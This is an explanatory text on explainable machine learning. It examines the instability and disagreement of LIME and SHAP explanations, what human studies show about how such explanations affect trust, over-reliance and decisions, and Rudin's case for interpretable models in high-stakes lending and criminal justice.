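An applicant can get several different explanations for the same score, even if each one does well on a faithfulness test. LIME relies on random samples, so a second run can change the explanation. A slightly different application, a different explanation method or a retrained model can also change it. Each cause needs its own measure and remedy, because fixing one leaves the others in place.

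### Running the same method twice

With 30 features, LIME can query only a tiny fraction of the possible masks, and each run draws different ones. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one record from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 samples per run and a 500-tree random forest as the black box. Each run picked five of the 30 features, but only three features appeared in all 100 runs.

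Zhou and colleagues measured stability with the Jaccard index, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67. Over 20 runs on the cancer record, LIME's lists of five averaged 0.59. They also explained a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs. For two patients, the averages were 0.26 and 0.18, so a pair of runs typically shared only one or two features.

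S-LIME keeps LIME's surrogate but decides how many samples it needs. The lasso adds features one at a time, choosing whichever is most correlated with the error still to be explained. If two candidates are nearly tied, a new set of samples can reverse their order. S-LIME therefore tests whether the gap between the top two is large enough to survive a repeat of the sampling. If not, it increases the number of samples from n to

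n × (z required / z observed)²

where z is the gap divided by its standard error. If 1,000 samples give a z of 0.8 and the test requires 1.645, S-LIME starts again with about 4,230. The Jaccard index rose to 0.85 for the cancer record and to 1.0 and 0.78 for the two patients. The method also needs an upper limit on samples, because no number of samples can separate two features that matter equally.

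BayesLIME reports the uncertainty instead. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, give each coefficient a 95% credible interval, a range that should contain the true value with 95% probability. If the intervals for income and debt overlap heavily, the user knows not to trust their order. The method also estimates the total number of samples needed for a given precision:

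4s² / (π̄ × (W / 1.96)²)

Here s² is the surrogate's weighted squared error, π̄ is the average sample weight and W sets the width of the interval. Halving W takes four times as many samples. Images of handwritten fours needed between 200 and 20,000 samples, depending on the image and the precision, so any fixed default will be larger than necessary for some inputs and too small for others.

Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by calculating them from 100 samples and checking whether they contained the coefficients calculated from 10,000. BayesLIME's intervals did so 91% to 97% of the time, and those from a similar version of KernelSHAP 88% to 98%. However, the "true value" in this test is LIME's own answer with more samples. If the kernel width gives income a coefficient of zero although the model uses income, BayesLIME's interval will narrow around zero as samples are added.

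*GLIME* traces much of the noise to LIME's sample weights. With 20 patches and the default kernel width for images (0.25), a sample that hides one patch has a weight of about one ten-millionth. Only about two in 100,000 random masks hide one patch or none. The samples then have so little total weight that LIME's penalty on large coefficients dominates the regression. The coefficients shrink towards zero, and their order is largely random.

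GLIME addresses this by building the weights into the sampling. It keeps each feature with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²)), where σ is the kernel width, and then counts all samples equally. If the weights in the loan example halve for each hidden feature, GLIME would keep each feature two-thirds of the time. The four masks would then appear in the proportions 4 : 2 : 2 : 1, which match the weights of 1, ½, ½ and ¼. With enough samples, GLIME and LIME therefore give the same explanation.

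On ImageNet photographs at the default width of 0.25, LIME's lists of the top 20 patches had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 between runs, even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME was stable with 200 to 400. This comparison overstates GLIME's advantage. Under GLIME's formula, any given patch is hidden about once in nine million draws at that width, so a few hundred samples would almost all be copies of the original photograph. Runs would agree because they used the same data, but they would provide no information about which patches matter. Another version of GLIME, which adds Gaussian noise to the input instead of hiding patches, was also stable and avoids this problem, but it explains how the model responds to noise rather than to hidden patches.

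### Two nearly identical applicants

David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed a measure in 2018 of how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Their local Lipschitz measure is

L(x) = the maximum, over inputs x′ near x, of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where φ(x) is the list of attributions for x and the double bars denote distance. A low value means that similar inputs get similar explanations. On this measure, Slack and colleagues found their Bayesian methods 53% more stable on average than LIME and KernelSHAP, although the Bayesian version of KernelSHAP brought no significant gain on German credit data. For methods that sample, the measure also picks up noise between runs. Two runs on the same record differ a little, and dividing that difference by a very small distance makes it look large.

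The model itself can also cause a high ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input. Suppose the lender counts an income as high from €40,000, and two applicants with low debt earn €40,100 and €39,900. The model scores them 0.9 and 0.3. With "no" as the baseline, the exact Shapley values are 0.45 for income and 0.25 for debt for the first applicant, and 0 and 0.1 for the second. If income is measured in thousands of euros, the ratio is about 2.4. For two applicants only €2 apart on either side of the threshold, it would be about 237. Both explanations are correct, and a method that made them more similar would hide the jump in the score that led to the second applicant being refused the loan.

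Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object to stability measures that ignore jumps in the model's output between nearby inputs. Their own measure is the average distance between the explanation of an input x and the explanations of inputs that are close to x and get a similar output from the model. They train a generator for each image to produce such inputs.

Kiourti and colleagues compared well-trained image networks with deliberately undertrained ones. An older measure, sensitivity, compares an input with nearby training examples that get the same predicted class. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it ranked Integrated Gradients the least stable method for a well-trained network but the fourth most stable for the undertrained one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both kinds of network, and they take this as evidence that it reflects the explanation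 method rather than the model.

The argument is sound, but the experiments only partly support it. A consistent ranking may still be wrong, and the study didn't test the Lipschitz measure itself. The tolerance was also loose. In the sample images, the network's raw score for the predicted class could differ by up to 5, which can change the odds of that class about 150-fold. SmoothGrad, the second most stable method, had the lowest faithfulness score, so choosing a method for its stability could mean choosing a less faithful one.

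### Two methods, one prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought raw scores from different methods could not be compared, and instead looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

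Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The table shows their values for two exact SHAP explanations of the prediction for the applicant with a high income and low debt. Independent replacement ranks income first and conditional replacement ranks debt first, but all the scores are positive. The first four measures use each method's top k features, with k = 2 here.

| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
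|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of top features on both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | share on both lists in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | share on both lists with the same sign | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | −1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs in the same order | 0 |

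With k = 1, feature agreement would also be 0. A report that two methods "agree" therefore means little without the measure and the value of k.

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. For a neural network trained on the records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on credit data, which had more features, and worse still on news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when scoring patches, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when scoring individual pixels. Sampling noise explains little of this disagreement, because the researchers used enough samples for the results to settle.

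The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with input × gradient, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad estimate the effect of a small change in a feature. Integrated Gradients and input × gradient also account for the feature's value or its distance from a baseline. An analyst who knows which of these measures matters can discard the methods that provide the other.

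Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the same prediction about a defendant and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants resolved conflicts with an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. When explanations disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the predictive model so that different explainers agree about it, with a setting that controls how much weight agreement gets. This could help a developer who wants a model that is easier to analyse, but not someone trying to settle a dispute about a model already in use. Two explainers can also agree and both be wrong. Using a single method doesn't guarantee agreement either. In Burger's experiment, changing LIME's sampler changed the top feature for many people,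 even though the surrogates fitted equally well.

### Retraining the model

Even a perfect explainer can give a different explanation after the lender retrains its model on the same data, because the new model may work differently. Researchers call the set of models that predict about equally well a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In the earlier example where the applicants with high incomes are exactly those who own homes, one model could use only income and another only home ownership, so faithful explanations of the two would name different features.

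Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a general limit on rankings of features by their importance across a dataset, such as their average absolute SHAP values. They consider three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce.
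- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in some order, with no ties. (For attributions, completeness has meant that the scores sum to the full gap, which is a separate requirement.)

The theorem assumes that training can produce two models in which some pair of features has opposite orders of importance. Suppose income matters more than home ownership in model A and less in model B. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. If income is first, the ranking is unfaithful to B, and if home ownership is first, it is unfaithful to A. Therefore, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

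The proof needs only this premise, so it doesn't depend on SHAP, the type of model or correlation. Correlation matters only because it makes the premise likely to hold. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores for one model, whereas this result applies even if the scores for each model are perfect.

Caraker and colleagues checked the impossibility theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The project contains 305 verified theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms. The impossibility theorem uses none of the axioms, but some of them are used in the results about how large the problem is and how averaging fixes it. The check shows that those results follow from the axioms, but not that the axioms describe real models.

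Good models don't always disagree about which of two correlated features matters more. If one feature has a clearly larger effect, nearly every good model may rank it first. Caraker and colleagues simulated this and measured the flip rate, which is the share of pairs of retrained models that rank two features in opposite orders. At a correlation of 0.7, the flip rate was about 50% when the features had equal effects and zero when the effects were 1.1 and 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, the same difference in effects gave a flip rate of 48% in one experiment and zero in another, so it's unclear how large the difference must be for models to agree on the order.

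### How lopsided the credit becomes

Boosted trees, which are common in lending, can exaggerate small differences between correlated features. Each new tree corrects the errors left by earlier ones. If the first tree happens to split on income, it also captures much of what a correlated feature could have contributed, and later trees have less reason to use that feature. Under the axioms, the ratio of the favoured feature's importance to the other's is

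1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is about 2.8. For two equally useful features and 100 trees, the favoured one would get about 74 splits and the other 26, and retraining could reverse them.

This formula assumes that a feature's importance is proportional to its number of splits and that the first split captures all the signal the two features share. Real trees don't fit these assumptions exactly. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.3, but the measured ratios were 2.0 for trees of depth 1, 1.3 for depth 3 and 2.5 for depth 10. At a correlation of 0.3, it predicts 1.1, but the measured ratio for the deepest trees was 2.2. Caraker and colleagues describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. For random forests, whose trees are trained independently, they expect the ratio to approach 1 as the number of trees grows.

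Rankings are also unstable on real data. Caraker and colleagues report instability in 68% of 77 public datasets, and consider this an underestimate because their test often missed modest instability. The figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how many feature pairs were affected in each.

### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues give up completeness to get a stable ranking. Their method, DASH, trains at least 25 models with different random seeds and averages each feature's absolute SHAP values across them. Suppose income leads in 13 of 25 models and a correlated feature leads in the other 12, and the leading feature is always 2.8 times as important as the other. Their average shares of the importance are then 0.51 and 0.49. A statistical test compares the gap between the two features with its variation across models. Here the gap is far too small to be significant,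 so the report should list the features as tied.

The number of models needed to keep the chance of a wrong order at about 5% is roughly

2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the true gap between the features' average importances and σ is the standard deviation of the gap from one model to another. In the breast cancer data, Δ was about 0.15σ for the least stable pair, so the formula requires about 120 models. In practice the pair still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25 models and stopped flipping with 50. The paper's summary promises flip rates below 1% with 25 models, but in its simulated comparison they were 3.1% to 3.8%, down from 16% to 19% for single models. A tie is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a test with too few models can miss a real difference.

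An average over 25 models describes what training on this data tends to produce, but it may not describe the model the lender uses. Suppose that model relies only on income, while about half of the 25 rely on home ownership instead. DASH would report a tie, and a refused applicant might be told that home ownership counted against them when the deployed model never used it. Caraker and colleagues suggest that lenders name tied features as joint reasons for a refusal. They call this practice compliant, but American credit rules require lenders to describe the factors actually scored. Caraker and colleagues also warn that a lender's stated reasons could change with the random seed. That would be troubling if a lender retrained often, but each set of reasons could still be accurate for the model that made the decision.

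The average is more useful to a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease, or to a developer deciding which features to collect. For someone debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability, alongside the average. A lender could also deploy the average of all 25 models' scores. Because Shapley values are linear, averaging an applicant's signed values across the models would give the exact values for the deployed system, as long as every model used the same baseline. DASH doesn't produce these values because it averages absolute values across a dataset.

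### Different explanations, different behaviour?

If two good models get different explanations, the models may work differently, or the explainer may have introduced the difference. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, 2026) tried to find out which by changing features and observing the predictions. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models of Californian house prices and 27 of wine quality, which they explained with SHAP and LIME.

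SHAP gave two models different top features in 10% of comparisons on the housing data and 12% on the wine data. Spieker and colleagues expected each of these models to react more strongly than the other to a change in its own top feature. That failed in 76% of cases on housing and 66% on wine. If each model had even odds of doing so, at least one would fail 75% of the time, so the differences between explanations revealed little or nothing about how the models responded. Part of the mismatch may come from comparing two different quantities, since SHAP averages over many replacement values while the test shifts one feature by a fixed amount.

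The attributions did better within a single model. On the housing data, shifting the top-ranked feature moved the prediction more than shifting the bottom-ranked one in 94% of cases for both SHAP and LIME. On the wine data, where the chemical measurements are correlated, this fell to 74% for SHAP and 80% for LIME. But 26% to 33% of the features with attributions near zero noticeably affected the prediction or the explanation when changed.

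LIME was much more consistent across models. Its top feature differed in only 3% of comparisons on the housing data and almost never on the wine data. Spieker and colleagues do not establish whether the agreement on wine arises because one feature dominates in all the models or because LIME's linear surrogates obscure real differences between them.

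## What explanations do to people's decisions

A faithful and stable explanation may not help the person who reads it. Researchers measure whether explanations help readers predict the model's outputs, improve readers' own decisions or increase their trust in the model, and often treat one of these outcomes as evidence of another.

Suppose a loan officer at the new branch reads that the model refused a debt-free pensioner for lack of a high income. The officer may find this sensible and trust the model more, and can now predict that it will refuse the next debt-free pensioner. But if 70% of such people would repay, as in the earlier example, an officer who follows the model will turn away mostly good customers.

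### Trust

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested whether trust depends on an explanation's faithfulness or on its alignment, meaning how well it matches what experts already know. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine advising an organisation on which image classifiers to adopt. For each classifier, participants saw an image with the supposedly important region highlighted and an F-score for the explanation's faithfulness. The researchers converted participants' verdicts to a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

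The F-score measures local fidelity as the share of altered inputs near the original for which the surrogate's output is the same as the black box's, or differs by less than a tolerance the user sets. In the loan example, LIME's equal-weight surrogate is off by 0.075 on all four scores, so its F-score is 0 with a tolerance of 0.05 and 1 with a tolerance of 0.1. In the study, Han and colleagues invented the F-scores and made them either very low or very high. They also drew the highlighted regions themselves and told participants that every model was 97% accurate.

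In one task, the classifiers distinguished pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, so the doctors were the experts. In another, they distinguished male from female monarch butterflies, and the students were the experts because Han and colleagues taught only them how to do this. The table shows how much the average verdict rose when one property of the explanation improved. Asterisks mark differences that stayed significant after a correction for the study's 36 tests.

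| Improvement in the explanation | X-rays: students (laypeople) | X-rays: doctors (experts) | Butterflies: doctors (laypeople) | Butterflies: students (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better alignment, high F-score | 0.23 | 1.81* | −0.10 | 1.50* |
| Better alignment, low F-score | 0 | 1.11* | 0.25 | 1.05* |
| Higher F-score, aligned | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Higher F-score, not aligned | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.80* | 0.05 |

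Alignment clearly affected the experts' trust, even when the F-score indicated that the explanation barely described the model. One doctor wrote that the heat maps mattered more "than any F value stats". Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople rely on faithfulness instead, but the evidence is thin. Only one of the four differences for laypeople was significant, and a higher F-score on aligned X-ray explanations raised the doctors' verdicts more than the students'.

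Explanations in general have a modest association with trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation in trust. More trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy. In the LIME study with wolves and huskies, the explanations usefully reduced students' trust in a bad classifier.

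### Predicting the model

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked 32 students with some training in computing or statistics to predict the outputs of neural networks before and after seeing explanations. One network classified incomes from census records and another film reviews. Each network was right on half the cases, so participants couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer. They also had to answer every question, whereas students in the original Anchors study could say "I don't know".

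LIME raised participants' accuracy in predicting the model's output by 11.25 percentage points on the income records, from a baseline of about 71%, but by only 1 point on the reviews. Anchors added 5 points on the records and 1.7 on the reviews, but neither gain was significant. An explanation that compared each input with a typical example added 9.5 points when participants predicted the output for an edited version of the input, but didn't help them with entirely new inputs.

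These results are weaker than they look. Hase and Bansal divided the same responses in two ways, by type of data and by type of test, which gave 20 comparisons. Two were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. The margins of error were around 9 points, so the study could have missed moderate benefits.

One of their examples shows how a correct explanation can fail to help. The network judged a review positive, and Anchors gave the single word "bittersweet" as the reason. The edited review replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and did not indicate that the prediction had flipped. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this question were correct.

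Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. On the reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation had helped.

Most of the recent prediction tests use the language-model simulators described earlier. In the small 2026 study that also tested people, explanations raised their confidence far more than their accuracy.

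### Diagnoses and other decisions

Regulators had suggested that explanations could help clinicians catch a model's errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They were shown AI predictions, some of which were deliberately and systematically biased. About half the clinicians also saw explanations, which, according to Michigan Engineering, highlighted the areas of the X-ray that the model had used most.

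Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With explanations, clinicians regained about 2.3 of the points they had lost to the biased models (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations may have helped somewhat, but clinicians who saw them still did much worse than with no AI. Highlighting shows which areas affected a model's prediction but not how, so a clinician can easily assume the reasoning was sound.

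Later evidence also suggests that explanations add little. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of classification tasks, excluding those that asked people to predict the model's output. The results are standardised mean differences, which are differences between group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. People given AI predictions and explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52, but better than people given only the predictions by just 0.09. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these differences are 5.2 and 0.9 points.

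Even the 0.09 may be too high, because the difference was 0.05 and not significant in studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations by example and −0.02 for counterfactuals, though Haag found no significant difference between the three types.

Studies of clinicians fit this pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 such studies, only eight of which had a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% with SmoothGrad explanations as well. The last increase was not significant. In another, 45 emergency physicians used a model with heat maps during real shifts and didn't change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate.

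### Accepting wrong advice along with right

Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. An explanation can reduce one while increasing the other. For a yes-or-no decision,

accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − b)

where p is the share of the AI's advice that is right, a is how often people accept right advice and b is how often they accept wrong advice. An explanation that simply makes advice more persuasive raises both a and b. Accuracy then improves if the AI is usually right, even though people are no better at spotting its mistakes.

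*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured a and b separately. The researchers asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. They chose the listings so that this advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Some participants also saw a written explanation. Some saw the model's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, which might have alerted them to doubtful cases.

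| Addition to the advice | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Change in accuracy | Change if advice were right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% | +2.9 points | +1.2 points |
| Separate conclusions | 69.8% → 74.7% | 58.1% → 64.2% | +2.2 points | −0.6 points |

The last column applies the formula, assuming that people would react to a worse model in the same way. The separate conclusions raised acceptance of wrong advice at least as much as acceptance of right advice, so they would do harm if the model were right less than about 55% of the time. Their overall gain was not statistically significant. The gain from explanations was significant, but Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. The increase in acceptance of wrong advice with explanations was small enough to be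 due to chance.

Being persuaded helped participants in this experiment. Their average accuracy in the four groups ranged from 61.8% to 66.9%, so they would have done better by accepting every prediction the model made. But if a lender's model is wrong about most debt-free pensioners, equally persuasive explanations would do harm at the new branch, however accurate the model was overall.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports that explanation interfaces improved users' trust and understanding, and that these improvements partly explained an increase in over-reliance. The interfaces would have seemed successful if only trust or understanding had been measured.

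Of the 33 medical studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested whether explanations protected clinicians against the model's mistakes. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians went along with the model 86% of the time on cases that researchers had deliberately made it misclassify. In the other, with 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy and did not change trust.

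### Where explanations helped

The most favourable large-scale result comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis, updated by AI agents, of 420 papers on generative AI. AI improved human performance more in experiments where it provided explanations. But those experiments may also have differed from the others in their tasks and participants, and Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the result provides little evidence about LIME or SHAP. On average, people and AI together still did worse than the better of the two alone.

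Some positive results depend on the advice that participants saw. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the advice was correct, so participants' accuracy was the rate at which they agreed with it. Anything that made the advice more convincing would therefore count as an improvement.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied laypeople reading radiology reports. On some tasks, both the AI and people working without it were wrong, yet people who saw the explanation of the AI's wrong prediction moved towards the right answer. Persuasion can't account for this, and the study suggests that the explanations led people to reflect on their own judgement.

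The effort needed to check a model's advice may explain part of the difference between studies. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A loan officer who reads "refused because the debt is high" can look at the application and may find that the debt was paid off last month. A list of coefficients, such as 0.45 for income and 0.25 for debt, gives the officer nothing to compare with the file. Looking at the application can expose a mistake in the record but not in how the model weighs debt.

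Other information can show people which advice to check. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), participants who classified cases without help scored 78.0%, and those who saw an AI's answers scored 79.0%, which was not a significant improvement. Participants scored significantly higher than the group without help when the AI also reported its confidence (82.5%) or assessed its own strengths and weaknesses (81.5%). The groups didn't differ in how well they felt they understood the AI.

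Designers can also discourage people from automatically accepting an AI's advice. Both medical studies that found a safety benefit did this. One deliberately added friction to using the AI, and the other presented contrasting explanations, like opposing arguments in court. Mishra and colleagues note that such measures reduce over-reliance but demand more effort, which is a real drawback in an emergency department.

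Explanations may also help people decide when to use a model. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which domain experts earned rewards for making predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Some first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic, much like a global surrogate. These experts judged their own ability more accurately, so they delegated more often and more effectively. They had studied the model before starting work, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial had to interpret a new heat map for each patient.

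## Whether high-stakes decisions should rest on such explanations

Experts who can choose when to use a model can ignore an explanation that doesn't help them, but a refused borrower or a prisoner up for parole can't, because somebody else chose both the model and the explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models in such cases instead of explaining black boxes.

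Rudin starts from the field's usual definition of an explanation, a second model that reproduces most of what a black box does. If the second model always agreed with the black box, a lender could discard the black box and use the second model. If it doesn't always agree, it misstates the black box's decision for at least one applicant. Rudin adds that when the data are tables of meaningful features, an interpretable model usually predicts about as well as a black box. If so, a lender that uses a black box accepts some wrong explanations for little or no gain in accuracy.

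### Redundant or wrong

The claim that a perfect surrogate is redundant is nearly true by definition. The exception is an exact copy that is too large to read, which may happen when a single tree reproduces a forest.

Rudin argues that if a surrogate's explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, nobody can trust the explanation or the black box, because the explanation is wrong the other 10% of the time. This conclusion is too strong, because a lender can run both models on the applicant in question, which takes one query, and withhold the explanation if they disagree. The problem is more serious for a regulator who has only the surrogate and its average fidelity, since most of the errors may fall on one small group.

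Checking whether a surrogate's predictions agree with the model's won't reveal whether it relies on different features, which Rudin considers the more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found an effect of race after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. In that case, the effect of race in ProPublica's model probably reflected nonlinear effects of the other features that a linear model couldn't capture.

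Anyone with the COMPAS scores and the arrest records can check ProPublica's other main finding without a surrogate. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

Rudin's dilemma has less force against explanations that don't try to replace the model. One query to the model settles whether a counterfactual such as "With low debt, we would have approved you" is true, although it leaves out almost everything else about the model. Rudin objects to counterfactuals on other grounds. What counts as the smallest change may differ from person to person, and officials often have to combine a score with facts that aren't in the record. COMPAS, for instance, ignores the seriousness of the current charge. A judge who could read the model would see the omission, but a counterfactual would probably not reveal it.

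### Three rules against 130 factors

COMPAS also supplies Rudin's best-known evidence about accuracy. It uses more than 130 factors, yet on data from Broward County, Florida, its true and false positive rates were similar to those of this interpretable model:

- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
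- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the list includes a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search took under a minute and proved that no other list of such rules does better on this objective.

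Rudin also points out that longer forms are more likely to contain clerical mistakes. If 1% of entries are wrong and the mistakes are independent, a form with 130 entries has at least one mistake 73% of the time, compared with 3% for a form with three. But this argument supports using fewer inputs rather than readable models, since a perfectly readable model with 37 inputs would still have a mistake on 31% of its forms.

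COMPAS is weaker evidence about complex models than it seems. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it, so it is a black box only because it is secret. It is also not very accurate, and extra complexity adds little when an outcome is so hard to predict. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time on the Florida data, and that a linear model with two features did about as well.

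### Why a simple model often exists

Rudin generally expects good simple models to exist because of the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well. If this set is very large, at least one model in it is likely to be readable. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) prove a version of this under certain conditions. They also found that when the Rashomon set was a large share of all the models considered, different algorithms tended to perform about equally well. When a developer sees this pattern, it is therefore a hint that a simpler model is worth looking for.

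The loan example also has a small Rashomon set. Suppose the scores in the table match real repayment rates, and the lender wants a short rule that predicts who will repay.

| Rule: predict repayment if | Wrong predictions per 1,000 | Applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| income is high and debt is low | 190 | 480 |
| income is high | 190 | 600 |
| debt is low | 198 | 500 |

Anyone can read these rules, and their error rates differ by less than one percentage point. But the second rule approves 120 people with high debts whom the first refuses, and the third approves 20 people without high incomes. A search that penalised length would choose the second rule over the first, because it is shorter and makes the same number of mistakes. The lender might prefer the first, since half of those 120 people won't repay. Readable rules let outsiders see which choice the lender made, but they don't settle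 who should get a loan.

### How well interpretable models predict now

Two comparisons from 2026 support different conclusions. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models identified people who had ever had a heart attack among 442,067 respondents to an American health survey. Its interpretable model was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature and a term for some pairs of features. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets.

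Both included tabular foundation models. Developers train these networks in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them synthetic. A lender then supplies its past records and a new applicant's data, and the network makes a prediction without further training. The scores below are AUCs, which measure the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random person who had the outcome than to a random person who didn't.

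| Data | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost (boosted trees) | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 0.8405 | 0.8430 | 0.8439 | 0.8440 |
| Loan defaults | 0.7147 | not tested | 0.7496 | 0.7644 |

On the heart data, replacing the EBM with the best foundation model would correctly order about 10 more of every 10,000 pairs of people. The foundation model took 19 minutes to score 88,413 people, while the EBM took a tenth of a second.

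The credit results seem to count much more strongly against Rudin, since logistic regression trails the best model by 0.05. But Baesens and colleagues included no modern interpretable model, so we can't tell how an EBM would have done. They also compressed any dataset with more than 99 features into mixtures of features, which would make even a logistic regression unreadable.

A benchmark of this kind can't fully test Rudin's claim. She says that analysts who can read a model notice problems in the data, fix them and fit a better model. In her work on New York City's electricity grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reworking the data brought significant improvements. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition on explaining black boxes. Rudin and colleagues submitted an interpretable model instead and reported that it was as accurate as neural networks.

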